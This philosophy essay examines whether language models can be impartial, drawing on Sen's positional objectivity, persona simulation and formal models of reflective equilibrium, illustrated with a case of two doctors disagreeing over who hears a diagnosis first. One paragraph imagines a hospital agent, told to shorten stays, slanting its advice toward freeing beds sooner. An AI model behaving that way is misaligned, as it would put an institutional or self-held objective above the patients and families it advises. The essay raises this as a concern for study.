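A more ambitious idea is that a language model might already contain the outsiders' perspectives. *Justice After Identity*, a draft paper by Neuman (2026), contrasts language models with Rawls's original position. Rawls sought impartiality by taking identity away, which Neuman compares to Thomas Nagel's "view from nowhere". A language model has no class, nationality or childhood of its own, but it has learned from the writing of people with many identities. It might therefore approach impartiality by accumulating identities, and offer a "view from everywhere".

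Neuman treats this as a hypothesis and gives four rival explanations of why a model's moral advice might sound impartial. Suppose that a model tells both doctors to ask the patient how far he wants his family involved. Each explanation could account for that answer:

| Neuman's explanation | How it could produce the answer |
| --- | --- |
| Rawlsian abstraction | The model applies a principle that does not depend on which person in the case one happens to be |
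| Corpus averaging | The training text contains both doctors' views, and the answer is a statistical compromise between them |
| Dominant discourse | The model reproduces the norms of educated, English-language professional institutions, such as medical schools |
| Alignment-induced universalism | Later training rewarded answers that sounded fair, inclusive and harmless |

The answer gives the decision to the patient, so it is the doctor's principle stated more politely, even though it sounds like a compromise. Neuman warns against this kind of mistake. A model that consistently uses the language of rights, tolerance and inclusion may be expressing a morality that comes from one particular history, and people who call the model unbiased make that morality the standard for judging all the others.

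He proposes comparing each model with its base model, the version that has had only its initial training on text. If the impartial tone appears only in the later version, the later training probably produced it, so the comparison would help to identify alignment-induced universalism. It would be less useful for separating corpus averaging from dominant discourse, because both work through the initial training text. These two explanations may also be similar in practice. Neuman points out that affluent and well-connected people produce and preserve more documents than others, and that marginalised groups may appear mainly in outsiders' descriptions. An average of such a collection would already lean towards the people who wrote most of it.

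Neuman would test for Rawlsian abstraction with invented societies, so that a model cannot rely on what it has read about familiar groups. Suppose a society of 90 Orins and 10 Taves (two of Neuman's names) must choose between two policies. Policy A gives each Orin an income of 50 and each Tave 10, while policy B gives them 45 and 30. The average income is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 46 under A and 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 30 = 43.5 under B. Someone who had an equal chance of being any of the hundred people and wanted the highest expected income would choose A. The economist John Harsanyi used reasoning of this kind to reach utilitarianism from behind his own version of the veil of ignorance. Rawls, who gives priority to the worst-off, would choose B.

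A model that chooses B for Rawls's reasons should still choose it whether researchers rename the Taves after a familiar minority or a familiar majority. If its choice changes with the names, it is responding to learned associations. Neuman also wants to test whether the model's choices depend on what it knows about its own position or merely on the word "fairness", by giving it no identity, a particular identity, or a veil of ignorance.

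His abstract announces data comparing human and model judgments, but the draft reports no results, so the view from everywhere remains a conjecture with proposed tests. A model that passed them might still be parochial in Sen's sense. The tests check whether it treats groups evenly when they differ in income, health or risk, but not where it got its idea of what is good for people. A model could treat Orins and Taves equally while assuming that every dying person in both groups wants to hear the prognosis alone.

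Neuman adds that a model's impartiality may depend on its having nothing at stake. A chatbot owns no property and has no family to support, so it fits Frazer's description of a spectator fairly well. Developers are now building agents with memory, long-term objectives and roles in organisations, and Neuman expects such an agent could become another interested party. If a hospital instructed an agent to shorten patients' stays, the agent's advice about whom to tell first might favour whichever conversation would free the bed sooner.

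### Simulated and actual consultation

A developer who doubts that a model's default answer reflects views from everywhere can use persona prompting, which means instructing the model to answer as a particular person. Neuman distinguishes three levels of imitation. In lexical mimicry, the model uses words and stories that people associate with a group. In attitudinal mimicry, it matches the group's average survey answers. In structural reconstruction, it reproduces how members of the group trade one value against another, where they disagree among themselves, and how their answers shift when the framing or the interests involved change. Neuman thinks only structural reconstruction would justify treating a persona as a serious simulation of someone's moral reasoning.

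A model playing the colleague at the lexical level would talk about family duty and sparing the patient pain. At the attitudinal level, if 70 per cent of doctors in his tradition would tell the family first, the model would do so about 70 per cent of the time. At the structural level, it would also make exceptions where those doctors would, perhaps when the patient is himself a doctor or his children are quarrelling over the inheritance. Neuman suggests testing personas with conflicting loyalties, such as a poor conservative or a religious progressive, because a model that relies on stereotypes will tend to reduce them to a single label.

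To find out which level a model has reached, researchers would need to put the same dilemmas to real people and to matching personas. Neuman would compare the average and spread of the answers, the reasons given, and the effect of reversing the identities in the case. Researchers therefore have to consult real people before they can trust simulated ones. If the two match closely, a persona might reasonably stand in for people on similar questions. Relying on it for a new kind of question, where nobody has made the comparison, would be riskier.

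Even an unvalidated persona can supply arguments. For example, it might tell the doctor that a frightened man may take in his prognosis better from his wife than from a near-stranger. The doctor can weigh that point on its merits, whatever its source. Neuman expects that policymakers could use validated personas to anticipate objections and notice burdens they had overlooked. These uses cover a good part of what Sen meant by enlightenment relevance, and a model can provide them at any hour at almost no cost.

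Testimony is harder to simulate. The Athenians needed to learn that some cities managed well without infanticide. A simulated foreigner could have told them so, but his statement would have been only as reliable as the texts it was based on, and nobody could have gone to his city to check. A real foreigner could have answered questions about how his city coped, including ones that no text had covered.

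A persona also cannot correct a mistake about the people it represents if the same mistake runs through everything the model has learned about them. It might tell the doctor that families in the colleague's tradition hide the truth from the patient. The colleague might reply that families do tell the patient, slowly, and that he has usually guessed. If most of the model's text on the subject came from outsiders who saw only concealment, the model may be unable to give that reply, and the doctor, who has read similar text, would find the persona convincing. If she asks the persona whether it is accurate, the answer comes from the same model.

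Consultation also gives people a share in the decision. Neuman writes that people have political standing as well as opinions, so a government cannot meet its duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say. He calls this "technocratic ventriloquism". In his view, the people affected must be able to correct how a model represents them, dispute the weight it gives them, and take part in the institutions that act on its advice.

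The colleague has no such claim on the doctor's hospital, because its rule will never govern him. The reason to ask him in person is that he may correct the doctor's picture of his tradition. But some of the hospital's patients may come from that tradition, and the rule will govern them. The hospital could use a persona to prepare for a meeting with their families, but it would still have to hold the meeting.

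## Positional objectivity: how a judgment depends on where it is made

Suppose the hospital does ask the colleague in person, and he explains why he goes to the family first. The doctor still has to decide how much weight to give his explanation. It may reflect only something about him, like his taste in food, or it may reflect something that anyone who worked where he works would notice. Sen's idea of positional objectivity helps distinguish these possibilities. A view is positionally objective if anyone in the same specified position would reach it. Sen set out the idea in the Lindley Lecture and in a 1993 article, *Positional Objectivity*, and later gave it a chapter in *The Idea of Justice*.

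### What anyone would see from there

Sen's simplest example is that the moon looks small from the earth. This is more than one person's impression, because anyone standing in the same place can confirm it. It is also consistent with what astronomers say about the moon's mass. In *The Idea of Justice* he adds that the sun and the moon look about the same size from the earth, which is why the moon can hide the sun in a total eclipse. Someone who wants to predict eclipses needs these apparent sizes and has no direct use for the masses. A person on the earth can also make true statements about how things look from elsewhere, such as that the sun and the moon would not look the same size from the moon.

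A position can include conditions other than place, such as knowing a language, being able to count or being colour-blind, because many people can share these conditions and would make much the same observations under them.

Sen takes two marks of subjectivity from the *Oxford English Dictionary*. The first is that a view has its source in the mind, which he calls mental manufacture. His example is an honest racist who is sure that members of some race have terrible characters but has never tried to observe any of them. The second, person sensitivity, is that a view is peculiar to one individual, so other people in the same position cannot reproduce it. The remark about the moon has neither mark. The racist's neighbours may all agree with him, so his view might lack the second mark, but it still has the first because it isn't based on observation.

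Thomas Nagel described a view as more objective the less it relies on the individual's make-up and position in the world. Sen accepts this for questions like the moon's mass, but adds that nobody literally has a view from nowhere. People construct what passes for one by comparing and scrutinising views from particular places, and Sen calls the result trans-positional.

For some questions, a trans-positional answer is of no use to the person who has to decide. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, looks at it, covers it with her palm and asks a friend what bets he would take on heads. Her view would take priority over his in any assessment of how the coin landed, but he cannot see what she sees. Anyone in his position should treat the chances as even rather than take a lopsided bet on a hunch, and this judgment is right for him even if the coin is showing tails.

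According to Monnet (2016), Sen adopted agent relativity, the idea that what a person has reason to do can depend on her own part in a situation. He then reworked it into positional objectivity to avoid ethical relativism, on which everyone could be right from their own position. Baujard and Gilardone (2016), in the conference draft *"Positional Views" as the Cornerstone of Sen's Idea of Justice*, call the relativist reading of Sen a complete misunderstanding. They argue that culture is only one of the conditions that make up a position, and that a person can belong to a society without sharing its prevailing view.

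A positionally objective view can also be wrong. Someone who knows no astronomy may conclude that the sun and moon are the same size because they look the same size. Sen uses Karl Marx's term "objective illusion" for such beliefs. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, writing about Marx, compared them to mirages rather than hallucinations, because a person who fails to see a mirage in the right conditions has something wrong with his eyes.

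### Long lives and many complaints

Sen's best evidence that such illusions matter comes from health surveys in India. In the early 1990s, people in Kerala had a life expectancy at birth of more than 70 years, compared with an Indian average of 57. They also reported by far the most illness. People in Bihar and Uttar Pradesh reported very little illness but died at very high rates. Christopher Murray and Lincoln Chen extended the comparison to the United States and found higher reported rates of illness there than in Kerala, disease by disease. Taken at face value, the reports would make the United States the least healthy of these places and Bihar and Uttar Pradesh the healthiest.

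Sen attributes the pattern to differences in schooling and medical care. Kerala had much higher literacy than the rest of India and the most extensive public health services. People who see doctors regularly become healthier but also learn to recognise what is wrong with them, so they have less illness and report more of it. The low reports of illness in Bihar reflected fairly accurately how health looks to someone with little schooling and few doctors nearby, rather than caprice. This outlook helps explain why people there sought less treatment.

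The doctor's view does not always take priority, though. A headache or nausea is part of the illness itself, and a doctor can hardly diagnose pain in a patient who feels none.

Women in rural India who answered questionnaires about gender inequality did not express any strong sense of disparity. Some people concluded that there was no real inequality, and that asking about it introduced an alien notion into a harmonious way of life. But figures on mortality, literacy and nutrition-related disease showed that women were systematically worse off. The women did perceive harmony, and Sen argues that this perception helped keep the inequality in place. In 2009 he reported that Indian women had become more dissatisfied with their health as the subject became political, and that a better understanding of the problem had helped to reduce the bias in mortality.

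### How much to count as part of a position

Whether a belief is positionally objective depends on how the position is specified. Sen imagines societies that reserve certain skilled occupations for men, which he calls S-societies, and asks whether people there who think women are worse at those skills hold a positionally objective belief. If the position is simply "living in an S-society", they do not, because someone can live there and consistently think otherwise. A critic can therefore challenge the belief from within the society.

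But suppose we add a person's schooling to the description of her position, then her social conditioning, then her tendency to conform. Eventually the description fits only people who hold the belief, so everyone in the position agrees. If every observation has causes, then for any person who believes *B*, we can find a description *D* detailed enough that anyone who fits *D* believes *B*. The statement "there is a position from which *B* is objective" is then true of every belief, so we learn nothing about a belief from it. To learn something, we have to choose a *D* that people who reject *B* could also fit.

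Sen did not always treat mental states the same way when describing a position. In 1992 he discussed a terrified man who mistakes a rolled umbrella for a gun. The sighting is positionally objective if his terror is part of the position, but not if the position is only that of a person looking in good light. In *The Idea of Justice* he prefers positional conditions that are general and "particularly non-mental". There, someone who takes a rope for a snake because he is unusually nervous has made a subjective mistake, but the mistake is positionally objective if the rope looks like a snake to everybody in dim light.

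Sen's later version requires the description of a position to be general and non-mental. This deals well with fear, but less well with upbringing. Being "taught from childhood that women cannot do this work" is not a mental state, and millions of people can share it, so it might still qualify as a position. Sen gives no measure of how general a description must be. A reasonable safeguard is to settle the description before looking at who holds the view, and to leave out anything included only because it produces the view.

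A person can observe correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. In a society that discourages girls from studying science, people correctly see few successful women scientists, but they are wrong if they conclude that women are no good at science. Others in the same society could notice the same shortage and blame the schools. Evidence from places where women have more opportunities would expose the error, which is the kind of help open impartiality is meant to provide.

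### Combining views from several positions

Sen writes that trans-positional assessment involves "discriminating aggregation". The assessor combines what people see from different positions but does not have to give every position equal weight. Sen compares this to social choice theory, the branch of economics that studies how to combine individual rankings into a collective one. He grants that a suitable trans-positional view may not exist or may be ambiguous.

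A small case shows how it can fail to exist. A hospital can tell the patient first, tell the family first, or tell them together, and three people rank the options:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor | Patient first | Together | Family first | The closer to patient first, the better |
| Wife | Together | Family first | Patient first | She does not want him to hear it alone |
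| Ward nurse | Family first | Patient first | Together | She has seen families fall apart in front of the patient |

Two of the three prefer "patient first" to "together", two prefer "together" to "family first", and two prefer "family first" to "patient first". Whichever option the hospital picks, a majority would prefer another.

The discrimination applies here because the nurse's ranking rests on scenes she has witnessed, and staff on other wards can say how common they are. If they are rare, she might move "together" above "patient first", and then "together" beats both other options. If they are common, the circle remains.

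Sen suggests that an assessor might give priority to one positional view because it ties the others together. In the Indian case, the tendency of people who see doctors to notice more illness explains both the death rates and the survey answers, while the surveys alone do not explain the death rates. He also suggests, following Nagel, that a claim looks subjective when it relies on personal observations that are hard for others to access and hard to fit with other knowledge. Finally, he says an assessor cannot arbitrarily anchor the result to any one position.

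### The two doctors

The positions of the doctor and her colleague have to be general, and the descriptions must not already contain their opinions. "Believes that illness happens to the family" would be no good as a description of his position. Suppose instead that they differ in how their hospitals work:

| | The doctor | Her colleague |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position | Usually sees patients alone, in a hospital whose staff do the nursing | Sees patients with relatives, who nurse them on the ward and at home |
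| What anyone there could notice | What patients ask, and what they want kept private, when no relative is listening | Whom patients turn to in the days after bad news, and who explains it to them again at night |
| What is hard to see from there | What happens to the news after the appointment | What a patient would say if his family left the room |
| A judgment someone there could consistently make instead | Wait until the patient's wife can be present | Tell the patient, and let him tell his relatives |

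The last row means that neither doctor's verdict is positionally objective. Other people could work in the same place, notice the same things and reach another verdict, and some members of the colleague's own tradition may well do so. But the colleague's observation that relatives have to explain the news again at night is positionally objective, because anyone working in his hospital would see it. The doctor should therefore believe him about this even though she has never seen it.

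Some of the disagreement might then go away. She can accept that relatives who do the nursing need to know early what is wrong with the patient, just as someone on the earth can accept a claim about how things look from the moon. He can accept that a patient who is never alone with his doctor has little chance to say what he wants kept from his family. Both claims are conditional on how a hospital works, so each doctor can accept both.

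A person's position can affect what they owe as well as what they see. Sen argues that Macbeth, as Duncan's murderer, has good reason to view the death differently from everyone else. In a more ordinary case from *The Idea of Justice*, a parent may properly give special weight to her own child's interests, but a public official who did the same in her work would be at fault. So the two doctors might not be disagreeing. If one promised her patient that he would hear first, and the other promised a family that he would speak to them first, each has a reason that the other lacks.

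Thomas (1997), in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, asks whether two people can face the same situation, agree about the values in it and still rightly reach different conclusions about what they ought to do. He says our first response must be no, because reasons for action depend on values. The promises suggest a way around this, since each doctor's own promise is part of that doctor's situation. But this only helps with individual patients, because a hospital writing a general rule has made no such promises and is more like the official than the parent.

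Once the observations and the promises are accounted for, the remaining question is whether a doctor may tell the family first when she has good reason to think that the patient, if asked, would want to hear before them. Neither doctor's observations on the ward answer it.

### Rejecting a distant judgment fairly

After all this, the doctor may still think her colleague is wrong. Whether she is being parochial depends on how she got there.

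She might find that his claim rests on no observation. If he says that patients who hear before their families usually despair, but he has always told the family first, his claim is closer to invention than to testimony. The claim may also be accurate about what people in his position see and still be an illusion. His patients may seem content not to be told only because relatives are always present when he asks them. Or his judgment may be sound where he works but not in a hospital where nurses, rather than relatives, look after patients at night.

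These grounds are all legitimate because she could also apply them to herself. She should ask whether she has ever watched a family hear first, and whether her patients seem glad to have heard first only because she asks them in her office. If she puts these questions only to him, she is treating her own position as the view from nowhere.

She cannot discredit his belief just by explaining where it came from. He learned it from his teachers, but she learned hers from her teachers, so the same argument would discredit both. Sen dismisses the Indian survey answers because death rates contradict them and he can explain how the answers arose, not merely because the respondents had little schooling. Without the death rates, his explanation would amount to saying that poor people do not know how they feel. An outsider can easily misuse the phrase "objective illusion" by applying it to anyone who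 disagrees with her.

Moral judgments often can't be checked against anything like the death rates. When they can't be, the doctor can say that she has considered her colleague's reasons and finds her own stronger, but she should not claim to have identified his mistake.

### Where a language model stands

A position in Sen's sense is a set of general conditions that influence what an observer can see, so a language model has one even though it isn't physically present on a ward. It was trained on written accounts of telling patients bad news but has never observed such a conversation. Its training data contains much more text in some languages than in others. Its information about a particular case is usually limited to what one person has typed.

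The last condition makes the model like the friend guessing at the covered coin. Suppose a daughter asks whether to tell her father his diagnosis. There may be a settled fact about what he would want, which he could supply, but the model has no access to it. At most, the model can give something like odds, based on what people like him tend to want, and say that she can ask him. Those odds have to come from the right population. If the model takes them from patients in one country and applies them to a father in another, its answer isn't right even for its own position.

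It could also repeat the error of ranking Bihar above Kerala in health because people in Bihar report less illness. Suppose a model uses the number of written complaints about concealment to judge how much patients resent it. Patients who read a lot, know their rights and have somewhere to publish will complain more, even though their doctors may conceal the least.

The trap applies to models too. A developer might ask the same model a thousand times and find that it nearly always says the patient should hear first. This rules out a random quirk, but agreement was almost certain because every answer came from the same training, so the developer has specified the position completely. A better check is to describe the position more generally, such as "trained mostly on English-language text", and compare several models that fit the description. If some consistently advise telling the family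 first, the original model's advice does not follow from reading mostly English, and the developer should look for a narrower cause, perhaps in the ratings or the written principles. If they all agree, the view may be positionally objective for models of that kind, but it could still be an illusion.

### Does the scrutiny have a standard?

In Sen's most persuasive examples, somebody can check the answer without settling whose position is better. The person with the coin lifts her palm, and officials count the dead. No comparable check can show whether a family may come before a patient. For cases like this, Sen offers scrutiny and discussion but no rule for deciding which views to discount. Baujard and Gilardone, who are sympathetic to Sen, observe that he never precisely defines public reasoning, although they think it is how people's views are supposed to become more trans-positional.

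Rasmussen and Den Uyl (2016) conclude that Sen's account, contrary to his claim, fails to include all perspectives on the nature of justice. Omissions alone are not a decisive objection, because an assessment that discriminates has to leave some things out. The objection is more serious if the method of leaving things out favours one side.

A preference for observations that other people can access and fit with what they already know may favour whoever keeps records. If the doctor's hospital surveys its patients and publishes the results, while the colleague's knowledge comes from years of talking to relatives in corridors, her observations will look more objective than his, though they may only be better documented. An assessor who realised that evidence was missing could correct for this by collecting it at the colleague's hospital.

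The fullest criticism comes from Mei's *Are Reasons Enough*, which compares Sen with the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur. Mei considers the charge that any procedure of reasoned scrutiny imposes a standard that misrepresents somebody's beliefs, and he does not think it succeeds in that form. He draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's reply that people in a public debate offer their view as one everyone should share, not as a local peculiarity for others to validate, so they have already accepted that others may test it.

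Mei himself objects that Sen expects people to turn their convictions into reasons that fit the existing rules of debate. Convictions, for Mei, are ethical beliefs that people inherit with a tradition and that make sense of their other judgments. He doesn't consider them irrational, but doubts that they translate well into such reasons. Native North Americans, the True Levellers and supporters of Henry George all rejected exclusive private property in land, on quite different ethical grounds. A debate that reduced their views to the merits of a land tax would leave out why each group thought such ownership was wrong.

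He also describes how the loss can happen without bad faith. One person asks another, "Is what you mean this?", and the other agrees to keep the conversation going, then later discovers that the terms have shifted. This could easily happen to the colleague. He says that an illness belongs to the family. The chair of the hospital's committee asks whether he means that relatives help patients cope, and he says yes, more or less. The committee then looks for evidence that they do, finds it mixed, and drops his proposal without examining what he originally said.

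Ricoeur thinks that no third party could be entirely neutral between two traditions, because she would need a neutral language to translate both into, and no such language exists. He treats impartiality as a value that people find within their own traditions and that obliges them to take an outsider's convictions seriously. On this view, the two doctors would learn the history and concepts behind each other's practice before they looked for shared reasons.

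This is good advice for the committee, and it conflicts with Sen less than Mei suggests, since describing the colleague's position well requires learning a lot about how he works and why. But it does expose a limit, because the doctor could spend ten years in her colleague's hospital and notice everything he notices without coming to believe that an illness belongs to the family. If they disagree about that conviction, being in his position will not be enough to make her share it. Ricoeur's approach might help her understand it, but she and the committee would still have to decide who hears the diagnosis first.

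## What happens when distant judgments enter reflective equilibrium

The committee could ask each doctor to include the other's judgments in their own reflection and adjust everything again. Critics of reflective equilibrium would expect this to change little, because they think the method mostly gives reasoners back the views they started with. We can use formal models of the method to check this, and to trace what happens to an outside judgment after a reasoner includes it.

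### What the critics expect

In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) traces the objection to Peter Singer's 1974 reply to Rawls. Most critics since then have argued that large differences between people's starting judgments survive reflection, because the method gives people too little reason to revise them.

This objection combines two complaints. The first, conservatism, is that a reasoner changes her mind too little, and Brandt shared it. The second, no-convergence, is that different people can follow the method without mistakes and still disagree at the end. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath pressed the second complaint in 2010. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, quote them on the idea that a good method should bring careful inquirers closer to agreement over time. Either complaint could be true without the other.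 For example, the doctor might revise most of her views and still disagree widely with her colleague.

If conservative reflection preserves most of a reasoner's starting judgments, it should also preserve a distant judgment that she has added to them. When her starting judgments are skewed, a conservative method might therefore protect the distant judgment as well as the prejudice.

### A score for reflection

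Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, replaced the method's metaphors of balance and fit with rules that a computer can follow. Their model starts from a fixed list of sentences about a topic, with the negation of each, and a fixed list of valid arguments that connect them. Freivogel illustrates it with four sentences, which come from a reconstruction of an article by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson:

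- *s1*: A judge must not frame an innocent person and have her executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- *s2*: A bystander may switch a runaway trolley onto another track, where it will kill one workman instead of five.
- *s3*: A bystander on a bridge must not push a fat man in front of the trolley to save the five.
- *s4*: A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else.

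If *s4* is true, then *s1* and *s3* are true and *s2* is false. So anyone who accepts *s2* has to reject *s4*. The example contains no other arguments.

In the model, a reasoner's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and her starting judgments are her initial commitments. Her theory is a set of sentences from the same list, called principles. The content of the theory is everything that follows from the principles, including the principles themselves.

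The model scores each combination of commitments and theory:

Z = αA·A + αS·S + αF·F

A stands for account, S for systematicity and F for faithfulness to the start. The three weights, αA, αS and αF, add up to 1. *N* is the number of sentences, not counting negations, so it is 4 in the trolley example.

| Measure | Formula | What goes into it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account | A = 1 − (*a*/*N*)² | *a* goes up by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each implication of the theory that the reasoner has not accepted |
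| Systematicity | S = 1 − ((*k* − 1)/*m*)² | *k* is the number of principles and *m* the number of sentences in the theory's content |
| Faithfulness | F = 1 − (*f*/*N*)² | *f* is the number of initial commitments that the reasoner has dropped or denied |

A theory with one principle always has a systematicity of 1. Adding new commitments does not lower faithfulness. Because the total mismatch is squared, the first mismatch lowers the score only slightly, and each further one lowers it by more.

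The reasoner picks the theory that scores highest with her current commitments, then the commitments that score highest with that theory, and repeats these steps until neither changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls and that the process always stops. They call the result a full equilibrium if no other combination scores higher and the commitments match the theory's content exactly.

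They also say that much of the debate about conservatism was premature, because the answer depends on the weights, and nobody had specified how much faithfulness a reasoner should give up for a tidier theory.

### Three ways in

A distant view could enter this model as an extra initial commitment, so that the reasoner has to account for it or accept a penalty for dropping it. It could also enter through the arguments. The model describes narrow reflective equilibrium, but Beisbart and colleagues suggest reading some of its arguments as valid only given certain background theories. An outsider who supplies a new background theory would then change which arguments are valid. The outsider could also go through the whole process from his own initial commitments and compare results with the reasoner.

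In the model, a reasoner may not accept both a sentence and its negation. If the doctor's initial commitments include "the patient must hear before his family", she cannot also accept her colleague's denial of it. She has to choose one or hold neither. She may, however, hold two sentences that conflict only through an argument, as *s2* and *s4* do. Whether she can add her colleague's view to her commitments therefore depends on which claim he puts forward. She can add his claim that relatives who nurse a patient need early warning, because it does not directly deny any of her commitments, and find out later whether it conflicts with them.

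### Adding a judgment to the start

Freivogel's reasoner starts with *s1*, *s2* and *s3*, and has no view on *s4*. Freivogel weights account at 0.55, systematicity at 0.35 and faithfulness at 0.10. Suppose the reasoner considers *s4* as her theory. It contradicts *s2*, which adds 1 to *a*, and she has not accepted *s4* itself, which adds another 0.3. Account is therefore 1 − (1.3/4)² = 0.894, and systematicity is 1. Her main alternative is to turn her three judgments into three principles, which fit those judgments almost perfectly, with an account of 0.994, but have a systematicity of only 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75. The weighted sum of account and systematicity is 0.842 for *s4* and 0.809 for the three principles, so she adopts *s4*.

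She then adjusts her commitments by accepting *s4* and replacing *s2* with its negation. Account rises to 1 and faithfulness falls to 1 − (1/4)² = 0.9375, which gives a total of 0.55 + 0.35 + 0.094 = 0.994. No other state scores higher. She has gone from thinking that the bystander may switch the trolley to thinking that he may not, because a single principle covers her other two judgments.

Freivogel's example stops there, and the calculations that follow are not in his paper or in the paper by Beisbart and colleagues, although they use the same formulas. Suppose a visitor from another moral tradition rejects *s4*, and the reasoner adds his denial, not-*s4*, to her initial commitments. It contradicts none of them and already follows from one of them, *s2*. The table gives the total score of four possible end states with and without his denial. The second set of weights, which Freivogel uses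 to check his results, is 0.55 for account, 0.20 for systematicity and 0.25 for faithfulness.

| Principles | Commitments at the end | First weights: original start | First weights: visitor added | Second weights: original start | Second weights: visitor added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *s4* | *s1*, not-*s2*, *s3*, *s4* | 0.994 | 0.975 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| *s2* | *s2*, not-*s4* | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
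| *s1*, *s2* | *s1*, *s2*, not-*s4* | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| *s1*, *s2*, *s3* | *s1*, *s2*, *s3*, not-*s4* | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.950 | 0.950 |

Only the score of *s4* changes, because the other three end states already agree with the visitor. At the first weights, *s4* drops to a tie with *s2*. At the second weights, it drops from first place to joint last. Two theories then tie for best, one with the principles *s1* and *s2* and the other with *s2* and *s3*.

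Once the visitor's judgment is in the start, moving from one principle to two lowers systematicity by 1/9 and raises faithfulness by 3/16. The move is an improvement if αS/9 is less than 3αF/16, that is, if faithfulness has more than about 0.59 times the weight of systematicity. With the original start, faithfulness would have needed more than four times the weight of systematicity before any rival in the table could beat *s4*. So a more conservative reasoner is more responsive to the visitor here, provided that she counts his judgment as part of her start.

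Alternating steps do not always lead her to the best-scoring state. At the first weights, with the visitor's judgment added, she begins with two principles, *s1* and *s2*, and drops her view about the bridge. She then finds that *s2* alone scores slightly better and drops her view about the judge as well. She ends up agreeing with the visitor and allowing the bystander to switch the trolley, but she has lost her opinion on whether a judge may frame an innocent person, which the visitor never questioned. At the second weights, the visitor's judgment changes which state scores best, but she still settles on *s1*, *s2* and *s3*, as she would have without him.

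Timing also matters. Suppose the visitor arrives after she has settled on *s4* at the first weights. If she replaces *s4* with its negation in her current commitments but leaves her initial commitments unchanged, *s4* is still the best theory for the rest of what she believes, and she restores it at the next step. If she adds his judgment to her initial commitments and resumes from where she was, *s4* still ties for the highest score, so she keeps it. She leaves *s4* only if she adds his judgment to her initial commitments and starts again from the beginning.

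*s2* already supported the visitor's judgment. Beisbart and colleagues give an example in which an added view has less support. It has seven sentences, two of which are incompatible principles. Each principle implies three judgments, one of which is implied by both. We can read one principle as the doctor's, that patients come first, and the other as her colleague's, that families come first. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

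| Initial commitments | Best theory |
| --- | --- |
| The three judgments that the patient principle implies | The patient principle |
| The same three, plus the family principle | The patient principle |
| The same three, plus two further judgments that the family principle implies | A tie between the patient principle and the family principle |
| The same three, plus one of those further judgments and the denial of the other | The patient principle |

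Adding the family principle alone does not change the result. The reasoner drops it because it contradicts one of her judgments and explains little else she believes. Adding two concrete judgments that the family principle would explain is enough to make the two principles equally well supported. The colleague would therefore do better to describe particular cases in which he is sure he acted rightly than to state his principle.

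This advice depends partly on the model giving every commitment the same weight. An outsider who divides his outlook into ten sentences therefore has more influence than one who expresses it in two. Beisbart and colleagues say they could add weights for individual commitments, but left them out to keep the model simple. With weights, the reasoner would also have to decide how strongly she holds a judgment she has taken from someone else.

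### Adding an argument

Instead of denying *s4*, the visitor could offer a better principle. Suppose he proposes that people may redirect a threat towards fewer people but must not use anyone's death as a means of saving others. This implies *s1*, *s2* and *s3* together, and rules out *s4*. The list now has five sentences. The new principle accounts for all the reasoner's initial commitments, so she can accept everything that it implies without dropping anything, and all three measures equal 1. No weights can give a higher total. Starting from her original three judgments, she also reaches it at once, under both sets of weights, although nobody asked her to accept it beforehand. (This calculation is again an addition to the published example.)

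She adopts the new principle because it fits what she already thinks. It corrects her theory and preserves *s2*, but it leaves her three starting judgments untouched. If those judgments were skewed, the best-fitting principle would be skewed too. An outside argument can also count against a judgment, by showing that it conflicts with others or by removing its support. A city that managed without infanticide would have counted against the Athenians' claim that the practice was necessary. But an argument can only work on commitments the reasoner already has, whereas an added judgment gives her something new to account for.

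Lohse (2024), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, studied what happens to a view that no reasoner starts with. His subject is Rawls's hope that citizens with different moral outlooks could all come to accept one political conception of justice. His list of sentences contains twelve everyday moral judgments, four general moral doctrines and the political conception. The reasoner starts with everyday judgments only. Lohse ran 70,000 processes, varying the arguments that connect the sentences, and recorded how often the reasoner accepted the conception. She accepted it in 74.5 per cent of cases when all four doctrines implied it. She never accepted it when all four contradicted it or when none of them had any logical connection with it.

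The last result is not very surprising, because Lohse's design gives a reasoner no other grounds for accepting the conception. He expects that the result might change if the list also included everyday political judgments that the conception could explain. The result still bears on the colleague's position. Suppose the doctor lets "an illness belongs to the family" into her reflection with no account of what follows from it. Nothing she believes would then count for or against it. Mei worries that a committee may turn a conviction into something else in order to discuss it, but if the committee leaves the conviction exactly as it is and connects it to nothing, the conviction has no effect.

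### Comparing separate starts

Suppose instead that the two doctors reflect separately and compare results afterwards. Freivogel's simulations come closest to this case. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments over seven sentences and gave each set two random starts, for a total of 26,000 reasoners, all with the first set of weights above. He analysed the 13,621 that reached at least one full equilibrium. About 77 per cent of these could reach only one, and the rest could reach more than one because the process sometimes breaks ties at random.

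In 2,444 pairs, each reasoner could reach exactly one full equilibrium. The two reached the same one in 648 of these pairs, or about 27 per cent. Freivogel thinks that reasoners would agree less often on real topics, which involve far more than seven sentences. He concludes that defenders of the method should accept that it can justify more than one view.

Partial agreement is more common. Freivogel calls two sets of commitments compatible if someone could hold both together without contradiction. Only 7 per cent of the pairs had compatible starting commitments, but 31 per cent of the paired results were compatible. About 27 per cent of the incompatible starts led to compatible results, while 17 per cent of the compatible starts led to incompatible ones. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57.

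This improvement is less impressive for two reasons. Random starts often contradict themselves, and Freivogel counts a self-contradictory start as incompatible with every other. Some of the improvement must therefore come from reasoners resolving their own contradictions rather than moving closer to each other. A reasoner with few opinions is also easily compatible with others. The one who ended with only *s2* and not-*s4* is compatible with almost anyone who would let the bystander switch the trolley, because she no longer has a view on the judge or the bridge.

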